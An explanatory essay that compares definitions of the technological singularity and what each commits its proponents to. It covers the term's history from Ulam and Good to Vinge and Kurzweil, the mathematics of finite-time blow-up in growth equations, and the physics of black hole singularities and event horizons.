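# Definitions of the technological singularity and what each commits its proponents to

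## Where the term came from and how to test a definition

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which technology changes so fast, or produces minds so capable, that human life afterwards has little in common with human life before. Writers on technology took the word from mathematics and physics, where it has exact meanings. In technology it has at least nine meanings, some of which contradict each other. People who say that a singularity is coming, or that it has already begun, as several technology executives said in 2026, often do not specify which meaning they intend.

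The choice of definition matters because each one has its own commitment, which is what must be true of the world for someone using that definition to be right. Someone who means that technology is speeding up could be right even if no machine ever outthinks a person, but someone who means that machines will outthink people could not.

### The first texts

The idea of self-improving machines is older than the term "singularity". *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) begins its list in 1847 with R. Thornton, editor of the periodical *Primitive Expounder*, who wondered whether better mechanical calculators might "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects". Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

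The term comes from a memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann* (1958), his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

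Those words are Ulam's. In the sentence just before, he quotes von Neumann directly on the chance that humanity may lose its present interest in science. In the singularity sentence, he uses no quotation marks, gives no date and does not say which speaker supplied the image. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that the sentence was already in its printed form in the first draft, "written in haste", that Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957. Ulam later revised the text around it, changing von Neumann's admiration for other people's "powers of divination" to admiration for their "powers of intuition", but he left the phrase unchanged.

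The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder points out in Backreaction's *What is a singularity?* (2014) that "essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. Ulam may well have intended the technical sense, since on the next page he compares von Neumann's way of forecasting from history to "analytic continuation", another term from complex analysis. But he never explains "essential singularity", and a mathematician can also use "essential" as an ordinary adjective.

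Later writers tend to attribute the words to von Neumann himself. Danaylov does so and adds a second sentence, which he labels "alleged", about progress becoming "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". That sentence does not appear in Ulam's passage. The record supports only the claim that Ulam used the word in print in 1958 while summarising a conversation with von Neumann.

The British statistician I. J. Good described what became the most influential mechanism for the singularity, but did not use the term. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), was based on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he amended the text in May 1964, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. In the published version, he imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines,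 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also briefly touched on prediction, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" about the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in a short opinion piece he published in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, said that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge's immediate concern was the problem this posed for novelists, who he thought could keep a world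 more than a century ahead intelligible only by putting a nuclear war in between.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) turned the idea into a forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The essay also established the standard history of the term by quoting both Ulam and Good as forerunners. Vinge correctly says that Ulam "paraphrased" von Neumann, but then writes that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which goes beyond what Ulam reported. He also notes that von Neumann seems to have been thinking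 of ordinary technical progress rather than superhuman minds, a difference that many later accounts omit.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Danaylov quotes the book's definition as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" and so deep in its effects that human life changes irreversibly. Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil defines the singularity as a period rather than an event. His definition doesn't mention superhuman intelligence, though it has a large place in his forecasts. Kurzweil is closer to Ulam's sentence than to Vinge in defining the singularity by the pace of change.

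### Four ideas that the definitions rely on

*Doubling time* is how long a growing quantity takes to double. Something that grows by 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years; at 3 percent it needs about 23. Under exponential growth the percentage stays constant, so the doubling time does too, and the quantity never becomes infinite. Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. People use "exponential" for both kinds of growth in everyday speech, and the founding texts sometimes do too. Vinge writes of an "exponential runaway" while describing new generations of minds that arrive at ever shorter intervals, which is faster than exponential growth if each generation improves on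 the last by the same factor.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do, about as well as they do it. Some definitions of the singularity mention AGI explicitly. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines the singularity as the point at which technology radically transforms society, "esp." the point at which AGI outpaces human intelligence. The "esp." joins two different events, and the definition leaves open whether the singularity has occurred if only one of them happens.

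*Superintelligence* is a mind that far surpasses humans in practically all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 1997 as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition Danaylov reproduces. Bostrom explicitly leaves open what the mind runs on and whether it has experiences. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify, and neither does an AGI that only matches people.

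*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems make better AI systems, which are then better at making AI systems themselves. A rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by this process is an *intelligence explosion*. Recursive self-improvement and superintelligence could each occur without the other. Two of Vinge's four routes, close links with computers and changes to the brain, would produce superhuman minds without any AI system designing another. AI systems might also improve on their predecessors by smaller and smaller steps and level off below the best humans.

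### Sandberg's nine meanings

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) is the most useful inventory. It collects nine meanings from the literature and names proponents for most of them.

| Meaning | What happens | A proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil |
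| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of further technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates a smarter-than-human mind | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge |
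| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Valentin Turchin |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings growing payoffs and growing instability, and ends in a crisis | Didier Sornette |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it stops speeding up and begins to slow | Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time | Few if any; perhaps Frank Tipler |

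Sandberg groups most of the literature under three headings (accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence) and complains that writers conflate things that are likely to happen together but need not. He says they also confuse whether the important thing is a point in time, a process or a long historical trend. People also differ on whether they expect one machine or small group to pull ahead or the whole economy to speed up, and on whether they have computer or historical timescales in mind.

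Two of the simple models in his paper illustrate that the meanings are independent. In the one he calls linear takeover, human intelligence stays at a fixed level *X* while machine intelligence follows *Y(t) = a + bt*. Machines pass humans at *t = (X − a)/b* and keep improving at the same rate, so superintelligence can emerge without acceleration. In the other, knowledge grows along an S-shaped (logistic) curve towards a ceiling *K*. Growth is fastest when knowledge reaches half of *K* and slows from then on. People who define the singularity as this inflexion point place it where acceleration ends, so they and those who believe in infinite progress cannot both be right about the same quantity.

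Sandberg remarks that even Vinge's essay uses several of the meanings, and the text supports this. Vinge opens with the acceleration of technology. He then says that superhuman minds will cause the change, that those minds will create still more intelligent ones, that human models "must be discarded", and that the new regime will differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals. These claims correspond to five rows of the table. He also describes the singularity's essence in two ways, first as "the superhumanity" and some pages later as "the intellectual runaway". In 1995 he gave another account, telling *Wired*, in an interview excerpted by Elon University, that the reason for the name is that things are "completely unknowable" beyond that point. Vinge probably expected all of these together and, if so, had little reason to distinguish them, but a reader who accepts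 only some of them does need to.

### Five questions for any definition

Each later section puts the same five questions to one of the definitions.

1. **What quantity or state does it concern?** World output and computing power per dollar are quantities. The existence of a mind better than any human at research is a state, which either obtains or does not.
2. **What shape does the change have?** It may be steady, exponential, hyperbolic, S-shaped or a single jump. Many definitions say only "rapid", and that fits nearly all of these.
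3. **Is it a point, a period or a threshold?** A point has a date. A period has a beginning and an end, which may be hard to locate. A threshold is a level, and a system can cross it slowly, without anyone noticing on the day.
4. **What does it say about prediction?** Some definitions say nothing. Those that call the future unpredictable need to add for whom, about which matters and how far ahead.
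5. **What observation would show it false?** If nothing could, the person who asserts it has made no claim about the world.

The fifth is the hardest, though not impossible, and Vinge made an honest attempt at it. He predicted that if the singularity were not going to develop, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work that further progress needed. Only part of his forecast of dates can be checked. He wrote that he would be surprised by an arrival after 2030, which readers can check if they agree on what counts as greater-than-human intelligence. But his abstract says that within thirty years people will have "the technological means" to create such an intelligence. Unless somebody created one, it is hard to see how anyone could establish whether the means existed by 2023.

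The sentence "the singularity will come by 2045", which uses Kurzweil's date, is looser, although the year makes it look like a firm forecast. It specifies no quantity or shape. "Come" suggests a point, whereas Kurzweil's definition describes a period. The sentence also doesn't address prediction, and all it establishes about refutation is that nobody can refute it before the end of 2045.

Suppose someone predicts a singularity by 2045. By the end of that year, cheap automation has world output growing by 10 percent a year, doubling about every seven years, and medicine and work have changed past recognition, but the best human scientists still outperform every machine. The forecaster can claim success if they meant accelerating change, but they were wrong by Vinge's test of superhumanity, since Vinge held that progress without superhuman minds would bring only "a glut of technical riches".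 Suppose instead that a machine has surpassed the best people in every field since 2041, but its owners run it so cautiously that output still grows by 3 percent a year. The forecast is then right by Vinge's test and wrong if it meant accelerating change. A forecaster who never said which meaning they intended can claim to have been right in both cases.

A prediction of the singularity can be tested if it specifies in advance what it is about, what threshold must be met, and what would prove it wrong. One example is "By the end of 2045, one AI system will do better than the leading human specialists in every major field of research, on problems that outsiders choose." This is about a state, sets a threshold, and fails if specialists in even one field still do better. Another is "Before 2046, world output will double within two years." This is about a quantity, requires average growth of about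 41 percent a year, and fails if the statistics show no such doubling before 2046. Either prediction could come true without the other, so a person who believes both needs evidence for each.

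## What a singularity is in mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving well. A function behaves well at a point if its value there, its rate of change, the rate at which that rate changes, and so on, are enough to determine its values nearby. Mathematicians calculate those values with a power series, a sum of higher and higher powers of the distance from the point. This method fails at a singularity, where the function may or may not become infinite.

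### Four kinds of singular point

The function *sin(x)/x* has no value at *x* = 0, where the formula gives zero divided by zero. Its values approach 1 as *x* approaches 0 from either side, so setting the missing value to 1 removes the singularity. Mathematicians call a singularity of this kind *removable*.

The function 1/*x* is also undefined at zero, but no value can fill the gap because the function grows without limit near zero. It is 10 at *x* = 0.1 and 1,000 at *x* = 0.001. This kind of singularity is called a *pole*. Poles are fairly harmless, since multiplying 1/*x* by *x* gives 1 everywhere except zero and leaves only a removable gap there. Hossenfelder notes in Backreaction that the product is a different function but keeps much of the information in the original.

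At a *corner*, a curve is unbroken but its slope jumps from one finite value to another. The absolute value |*x*|, for example, has a slope of −1 to the left of *x* = 0 and +1 to the right, so it has no slope at zero itself. If world output grew by 2 percent a year until one midnight and by 10 percent a year from then on, its graph would have a corner at that midnight.

The *essential singularity* belongs to the study of complex numbers, which have two parts and so form a plane. A complex variable *z* can therefore approach zero from any direction, and the behaviour of *exp(1/z)* depends on the direction. The function goes to infinity as *z* approaches from the right and to zero as *z* approaches from the left. If *z* approaches from directly above, the function keeps circling among numbers of size 1 and never settles. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Essential singular point* defines the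 term by this lack of any limit, finite or infinite. Multiplying the function by a power of *z* still doesn't give it a limit, because *exp(1/z)* is the sum 1 + 1/*z* + 1/(2*z*²) + 1/(6*z*³) + …, which contains infinitely many negative powers, whereas the series at a pole contains only finitely many.

In 1879, the French mathematician Émile Picard published a theorem about how functions behave near an essential singularity. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Picard theorem*, a function takes every complex value, with at most one exception, infinitely often in any region around an essential singularity, however small. The function *exp(1/z)* never equals 0, which is its one exception. It equals 5, for instance, at *z* = 1/(ln 5 + 2π*ik*) for every whole number *k*, and these points approach zero as *k* grows.

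### Can Ulam's phrase bear the technical sense?

Ulam's sentence about his conversation with von Neumann has technology approaching an "essential singularity". Hossenfelder thinks that this refers to a breakdown of prediction rather than to anything becoming infinite. Her example is *exp(−1/x)*. As *x* falls to zero through positive numbers, the function goes to zero, and so do its rate of change and every further derivative. A power series built from those values is zero everywhere, so it gives no information about what the function does next. (The example works only from the positive side. From the negative side the function goes to infinity.)

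Taking time as the variable, suppose a quantity is zero until noon and equals *exp(−1/t)* when *t* hours have passed since noon. The curve is smooth, without a jump or a corner. A perfect record of the morning would show a flat line, with nothing in its slope or curvature to suggest a change. Even a perfect method of extrapolation would forecast zero for one o'clock, when the quantity is about 0.37.

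Hossenfelder's reading fits the end of Ulam's sentence, where human affairs cannot continue as people know them. It fits the beginning less well, because "ever accelerating progress" towards a point sounds more like a pole. Extrapolation also fails at poles. For example, the series for 1/(1 − *x*) built at *x* = 0 diverges beyond *x* = 1. Picard's theorem has no sensible counterpart in history, since technology would have to pass through almost every possible level infinitely often in its last moments. In the technical sense, the phrase therefore works only as an image of failed extrapolation, and nothing in the passage shows that Ulam meant more than that.

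Hossenfelder goes further and says that none of the definitions of the technological singularity has anything to do with a real singularity. This seems too strong. A commenter on her post pointed out that if better technology speeds up its own development, the equation for its growth can have a solution that becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the strict sense. She replied that a theory that diverges has left the range in which it applies. That is a good reason to doubt the forecast, but the equation still has a singularity.

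### How a growing quantity reaches infinity

Let *x* be some quantity and *t* the time in years. A simple equation for growth that feeds on itself is

*dx/dt = a·x^p*

The left side is the speed at which *x* grows. The constant *a* scales this speed, and the power *p* sets how strongly it depends on *x*. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the percentage growth rate, *a·x^(p−1)*. If *p* = 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *p* is greater than 1, the rate rises with *x* and growth is hyperbolic.

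To solve the equation, collect everything that involves *x* on one side, which gives *dx/x^p = a·dt*. Then add up both sides from year 0, when *x* has the value *x₀*, to year *t*. For any *p* above 1 the result is

*1/x₀^(p−1) − 1/x^(p−1) = (p − 1)·a·t*

As *x* grows, the term *1/x^(p−1)* shrinks, and *x* becomes infinite when the term reaches zero. That happens at

*t\* = 1/((p − 1)·a·x₀^(p−1))*

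This is a finite date, and mathematicians say that the solution *blows up* there.

If *x* starts at 1 and *a* is 0.02, growth begins at 2 percent a year whatever the value of *p*. With *p* = 1, the solution is *x = e^(0.02t)*, which never becomes infinite. With *p* = 2, it is *x = 1/(1 − 0.02t)*, which becomes infinite at year 50. With *p* = 1.1, *x* becomes infinite at year 500.

| Year | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.1 | *p* = 2 |
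|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 2.30 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 2.81 | 50.00 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 2.87 | infinite |

With *p* = 1, every doubling takes about 35 years. With *p* = 2, the first doubling takes 25 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

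Early data barely separate these cases. After ten years the exponential is at 1.22 and the *p* = 2 curve is at 1.25, a gap of a little over 2 percent that measurement error could easily hide. An exponential with growth of about 2.2 percent a year fits the values 1 and 1.25 exactly, but it forecasts 3.05 for year 50, when the true curve is infinite. Most of the growth comes at the end. The *p* = 2 curve takes 40 years to get from 1 to 5 and only nine more to reach 50.

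The blow-up date is also very sensitive to *p*. At *p* = 1.01 it is year 5000. A researcher who knew that *p* lies between 1 and 1.1 could conclude only that the blow-up comes in year 500, later, or never.

### Faster than exponential growth without a singularity

In *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, published on Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones objects to deriving a singularity from exponential trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If engineers make a device 20 percent better every year, its improvement is exponential, but a singularity would require that percentage to keep rising without limit. Jones notes that the industrial revolution was not a singularity in this sense, because the rate of change rose and then settled at its new level.

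Even if the percentage growth rate of a quantity *x* rises without limit, *x* may not become infinite at a finite date. If *x* grows at a speed *F(x)*, climbing a small distance *dx* takes *dx/F(x)* years, so the climb to infinity takes the integral of 1/*F(x)* from the starting value to infinity. As *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) states, *x* becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if this total is finite. For *F* = 0.02*x*², starting from 1, the total is 50 years. For *F* = 0.02*x*, each doubling takes about 35 years and reaching infinity takes infinitely many doublings, so the total is infinite.

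A double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, falls between the two. Sandberg gives an equation of this type. With an initial growth rate of 2 percent, it becomes *dx/dt = 0.02·x·(1 + ln x)*, where *ln* is the natural logarithm. Its solution is *x = exp(e^(0.02t) − 1)*. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, and *x* reaches 5.6 at year 50, 595 at year 100 and about 2 × 10²³ at year 200. But *e^(0.02t)* is finite at every date, so *x* is too. Each doubling takes less time than the last, with the hundredth taking about half a year and the thousandth about a twentieth of a year. These times shrink too slowly for their sum to have an upper limit, as with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ….

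Squaring the logarithm gives *dx/dt = 0.02·x·(1 + (ln x)²)*, whose solution also starts growing at 2 percent a year but becomes infinite between years 78 and 79. At year 50 the solution is only 4.7, and it stays below the double exponential, which never becomes infinite, until about year 56.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, concludes that if the growth equation can take any form, nobody can tell from returns over a finite period whether a process will blow up. The worked example supports this, since after ten years the double exponential and the *p* = 2 curve are both about 1.25 and differ by less than a fifth of a percent. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows as *e^(0.05t²)*, with *t* in months,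 and always stays finite, even though its early growth looks like the run-up to a singularity.

A second difficulty, which Ord raises, is that these equations assume growth compounds at every instant, whereas real improvements often come in steps that each take time. No finite number of finite steps can add up to infinity, however fast the steps grow. If the *p* = 2 quantity compounds once a year, so that each year adds 0.02*x*², it is about 18 in year 50, when the continuous version is infinite. By year 60 it is roughly 10³⁶, which is still finite.

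A stepwise process can reach infinity by some date only if it completes infinitely many steps before then. The waits between steps therefore have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total is finite. Waits that halve each time have a finite total, but waits of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not. The size of the steps hardly matters, since adding just 1 each time is enough when the total wait is finite, and even multiplying by a billion is not enough otherwise. Anyone who predicts a literal infinity from a cycle of improvement therefore has to hold that the time for one cycle can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely.

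### Infinity depends on the scale

Whether a quantity becomes infinite also depends on how one measures it. Take the *p* = 2 case again and convert *x* into a score *y = x/(1 + x)*. An *x* of 1 becomes 0.5, an *x* of 9 becomes 0.9 and an *x* of 99 becomes 0.99. For positive *x*, more *x* always means a higher score, so both scales put things in the same order. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *x* gives *y = 1/(1/x + 1)*, and since 1/*x* = 1 − 0.02*t*,

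*y = 1/(2 − 0.02t)*

At year 50, when *x* becomes infinite, *y* equals 1 and continues to grow smoothly. It obeys the same growth equation, *dy/dt = 0.02y²*, but starts from 0.5 and so becomes infinite at year 100. Two forecasters who applied the same equation to the same process would predict different dates if one measured *x* and the other *y*.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (Kevrekidis, Siettos and Kevrekidis, 2016) uses this freedom to solve a practical problem. Computer programs that solve equations fail as a solution nears infinity. The paper's method follows *x* until it is large, switches to the reciprocal 1/*x*, which passes through zero, and then switches back to *x*, which returns from minus infinity. The slope of a rod behaves the same way as the rod turns through the vertical. The slope goes to infinity and comes back negative, while the rod itself turns smoothly past 90 degrees.

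If *x* is a number of people or machines, however, it cannot be negative, so scores above 1 correspond to nothing. The process may not continue after year 50, even though the formula for *y* continues smoothly.

Some changes of scale leave a singularity in place. If *x* goes to infinity at year 50, its logarithm does too, only more slowly. The difference between exponential and linear growth depends more on the choice of scale. Ord's example is Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess players and are logarithms of a more basic measure based on the odds of winning. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, so the same progress is exponential on the odds scale, and both descriptions are correct. A singularity survives when both scales are unbounded, so that passing every level on one means passing every level on the other. It can disappear when one of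 them has an upper bound, as *y* does for positive *x*.

Ord's example of a scale with a top is reliability. A machine that fails once in 100 tasks averages 100 tasks per failure, and one that fails once in 1,000 averages 1,000. If it stops failing, the number of tasks per failure becomes infinite, but the success rate has only risen from 99.9 to 100 percent. Ord finds a similar feature in the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress published by the evaluation organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks METR tests, however long they were. The system could still lack abilities that those tasks don't require, and another system could be far more capable.

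This matters a great deal for intelligence, which has no agreed unit. Researchers disagree about what to measure, and Ord adds that even if they agreed on how to rank every system from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not fix the numbers. Any scale that preserved the order would be as good as any other, and some of those scales would reach infinity where others reached 1. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) defines a singularity as "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time" and distinguishes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise far beyond the human level, from an intelligence singularity, which is infinite intelligence in finite time. Only the singularity requires a scale whose numbers are meaningful beyond their order, since a ranking and a clock are enough to identify a rapid rise past the human level.

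Operations per second are such a scale. We can count them without knowing anything about the growth equation, and twice as many is twice as much computing. A prediction that computing speed will become infinite is therefore definite, and probably false. But it is a prediction about speed rather than intelligence, and Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make present AI systems good at tasks where the quality of an answer can't be checked automatically. Someone who predicts infinite intelligence has to name a scale, explain what one more unit would enable a system to do, and show that each further unit would keep adding something. Otherwise, the infinity may come only from the choice of scale.

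## Singularities and event horizons in physics

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity, a spacetime has a singularity if some path through it stops after a finite length and cannot continue. A path is a chain of events, such as everything that happens to one person from moment to moment. For someone on a path that stops, time ends at some finite reading on her watch. The best-known examples are black holes, regions that even light cannot leave.

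A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary from which nothing inside can escape, not even a signal. Writers on technology often confuse the horizon with the singularity, but an analogy that works for one usually fails for the other.

### Paths that end

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009, revised 2025) gives the "semiofficial" definition: a spacetime is singular if it is maximal, meaning already as large as it can be, and contains a path of finite length that can't be extended. "Length" here is a technical measure that applies to the paths of light as well as those of people. Requiring the spacetime to be maximal excludes cases where paths end only because a region has been removed. If you cut a disc out of a sheet of paper, for example, lines that crossed the disc stop at the edge of the hole, but they continue once you put the disc back.

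In 1968, the physicist Robert Geroch described a spacetime that is a hard case even for the semiofficial definition. Anyone who falls freely in it can go on for ever, but an astronaut with a finite supply of fuel can steer onto a path that ends after a finite time for her. The definition counts this spacetime as non-singular because her path is infinitely long by the technical measure.

Physicists identify a singularity by paths through spacetime that end, though many people think of it as a point of infinite curvature. Curvature shows up as tidal force, the difference between gravity's pull on your feet and its pull on your head, and it grows without limit towards the centre of a standard black hole. But physicists also know of paths that end without curvature growing this way, and of cases where curvature grows without limit but no path ends. A singularity is not strictly a point, because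 a path that reached a point in spacetime could pass through it and carry on.

The Big Bang has no location in time for the same reason. No event occurs at "time zero", and if cosmologists used the logarithm of time instead, that label would be minus infinity. Changing the scale can remove the infinity from a growing quantity, but it does not remove the singularity, because a clock whose path ends records a finite total time however the dates are labelled.

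### What Penrose proved

In 1939, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder calculated that a perfectly spherical star collapsing under its own gravity would form a singularity. Their result was easy to dismiss because all the matter in such a star falls towards the same point, while matter in a real, irregular star might miss it. Roger Penrose proved in 1965 that irregularities don't prevent a singularity once the collapse has gone far enough.

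"Far enough" means that a *trapped surface* has formed. If the surface of an ordinary sphere flashes all at once, one shell of light moves outwards and grows while another moves inwards and shrinks. At a trapped surface, both shrink. Penrose also assumed that gravity focuses light and never spreads it, which follows from Einstein's equations if no matter has negative energy. His last main assumption was that spacetime has a slice, roughly all of space at one moment, which every possible path of matter or light crosses exactly once. This slice must not close up on itself like the surface of a ball. From these assumptions, he proved that at least one ray of light stops after a finite length.

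Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, sets out the steps. Let *u* be the rate at which a narrow beam from the trapped surface shrinks, as a fraction of its cross-section, and let *λ* measure distance along the beam. The focusing assumption gives

*du/dλ ≥ u²/2*

This is the *p* = 2 growth equation with an inequality in place of the equals sign. If the beam lasts long enough, *u* therefore becomes infinite by *λ = 2/u₀* at the latest, where *u₀* is its starting value. For *u₀* = 0.1, this would happen within 20 units of *λ*.

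That infinity only marks where neighbouring rays cross, as they do behind a lens, and is not itself the singularity. *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem* (2014) notes that rays also focus in flat spacetime, which has no singularities. The proof therefore needs a further step, which supposes that every ray lasts long enough to reach its crossing point. The boundary of everything that light from the trapped surface can influence would then be finite and closed. This is impossible in a spacetime whose slices do not close up, so at least one ray must end before it reaches its crossing point.

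Penrose's 1965 theorem proves less than people often credit it with. Landsman (2022), in *Penrose's 1965 singularity theorem*, stresses that it does not concern event horizons or establish that curvature becomes infinite. To conclude that a collapsing star becomes a black hole, physicists also need a version of cosmic censorship, Penrose's later conjecture that, roughly, horizons hide such singularities from outside view. According to *Light Rays, Singularities, and All That* (2019), people call the result a singularity theorem because they presume that the light ray in the theorem stops for the same reason as in the simplest black hole. In 1970, Stephen Hawking and Penrose supplied the separate argument needed for the Big Bang.

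Penrose listed ways to escape the conclusion. Energy might be negative somewhere, Einstein's equations might fail, spacetime might extend further than the model does, or the concept of spacetime might lose its meaning at very high curvature, possibly because of quantum effects. Many physicists expect quantum effects to provide the escape, and there are precedents for infinities that belong only to a theory. Newton's theory gives infinite values at a point mass, but nobody believes that anything in nature is infinite there. On Soft Machines, Jones gives an example from his own field. The physicist Sam Edwards treated long-chain molecules as wiggly at every scale, which led to infinities in his theory. These did no harm because real chains stop wiggling at the size of an atom.

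On this view, Penrose found where general relativity stops working. Romero goes further and says that singularities are only gaps in a model, not things. I think the precedents make this plausible, but they don't prove it, and the theorem doesn't settle whether a singularity is a gap in the model or a real edge of spacetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some physicists and philosophers accept singularities as real features of spacetime, and that work by Aron Wall in 2013 raised serious problems for the hope that quantum effects will remove them.

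### The horizon

In 1916, Karl Schwarzschild published the solution of Einstein's equations for the space around a spherical mass. His formula contains the term 1 − 2*m/r* and its reciprocal, where *r* is the radius and *m* is the mass expressed as a length. At *r* = 2*m* the term is zero and the reciprocal is infinite. Georges Lemaître correctly described this singularity as "fictitious" in 1933, but Einstein still called the radius singular in 1939.

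The solution breaks down at *r* = 2*m* only because of the choice of coordinates. Longitude fails in the same way at the North Pole, where all the meridians meet but the ice is ordinary. In *No Way Back*, Lewis and Kwan (2007) write the solution in coordinates that go back to Arthur Eddington and David Finkelstein. The terms that involve time and radius then have finite coefficients of 0, 2 and 2 at *r* = 2*m*. The singularity at *r* = 0 remains in any coordinates because the curvature grows without limit there.

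Finkelstein explained *r* = 2*m* as a one-way surface in 1958. Ulam had drafted his sentence about an "essential singularity" by December 1957, so the modern picture of a black hole almost certainly did not influence it. Vinge later introduced the comparison to black holes.

The Sun would have to shrink to a radius of 2.95 km to become a black hole. The radius is proportional to the mass, so a black hole of 4.3 million solar masses, about the mass of the one at the centre of our galaxy, has a horizon with a radius of about 12.7 million km. Light covers half that radius, *m*, in 21.2 seconds. Lewis and Kwan give the longest possible time between the horizon and the singularity as π*m*, or about 66.5 seconds. Someone who falls freely from far away has 4*m*/3, or about 28 seconds.

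A rocket can lengthen those 28 seconds, though firing it for too long shortens them again. *Prolonging The Inevitable* (2024) adds that nobody who falls in from outside can quite reach the maximum. No engine can exceed that maximum because, as LibreTexts explains, *r* acts like a time coordinate inside the horizon. Smaller values of *r* lie in the traveller's future, so she cannot steer away from *r* = 0.

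She notices nothing special as she crosses. By the standard formula for tidal force, gravity accelerates her feet about 0.001 metres per second squared more than her head, roughly a ten-thousandth of gravity on Earth. At the horizon of a black hole of ten solar masses, the same formula gives a difference of about 20 million times Earth's gravity. The blog post *The event horizon is near* claims that anyone who gets near a horizon is "ripped apart", which is true for that black hole but not for the one she enters.

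A friend who stays far away instead sees the traveller's watch tick more and more slowly as her light reddens and fades. The friend never sees her cross, because light takes longer to escape the closer she is to the horizon, and light from inside never escapes.

No local measurement can find the horizon. It is the boundary of the region from which nothing can ever escape, so its position today depends on what will fall in later. If a star falls in tomorrow, someone just outside the 12.7 million km radius today may already be inside the horizon.

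### Testing the analogies

An event horizon is a point of no return. TechRound, for example, explained Altman's 2025 claim to be past the "event horizon" as a tipping point of this kind. In physics, nothing a traveller does after crossing the horizon can get them out. The analogy therefore holds only if nobody could restore some earlier condition, such as human control over AI systems, whatever they did. Difficulty or unwillingness is not enough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, says that people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and don't do so mainly out of greed. If he is right, society has not crossed a horizon as far as control is concerned, even if it never turns back.

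It is also the horizon that prevents observers who stay outside from seeing in. The traveller who crosses it can still see light that follows her. In the analogy, people before the transition are outside and people after it are inside, so information can pass from earlier to later but not back. That is true of every date in history, since nobody in 2026 receives signals from 2027. The analogy therefore adds something only if it means that people before the transition cannot work out what will happen after it.

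Vinge's claim that the future becomes unpredictable fits the singularity rather than the horizon, because prediction does not break down at the horizon, as Hossenfelder explains on Backreaction. Physicists calculated the 66.5 seconds without visiting a black hole. Vinge's 1983 phrase did refer to the centre of the black hole, but later writers have been less careful. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* says that observation becomes impossible past the point where spacetime breaks down, although the view from outside is already lost at the horizon. It then asks whether people are reaching "that point of no return".

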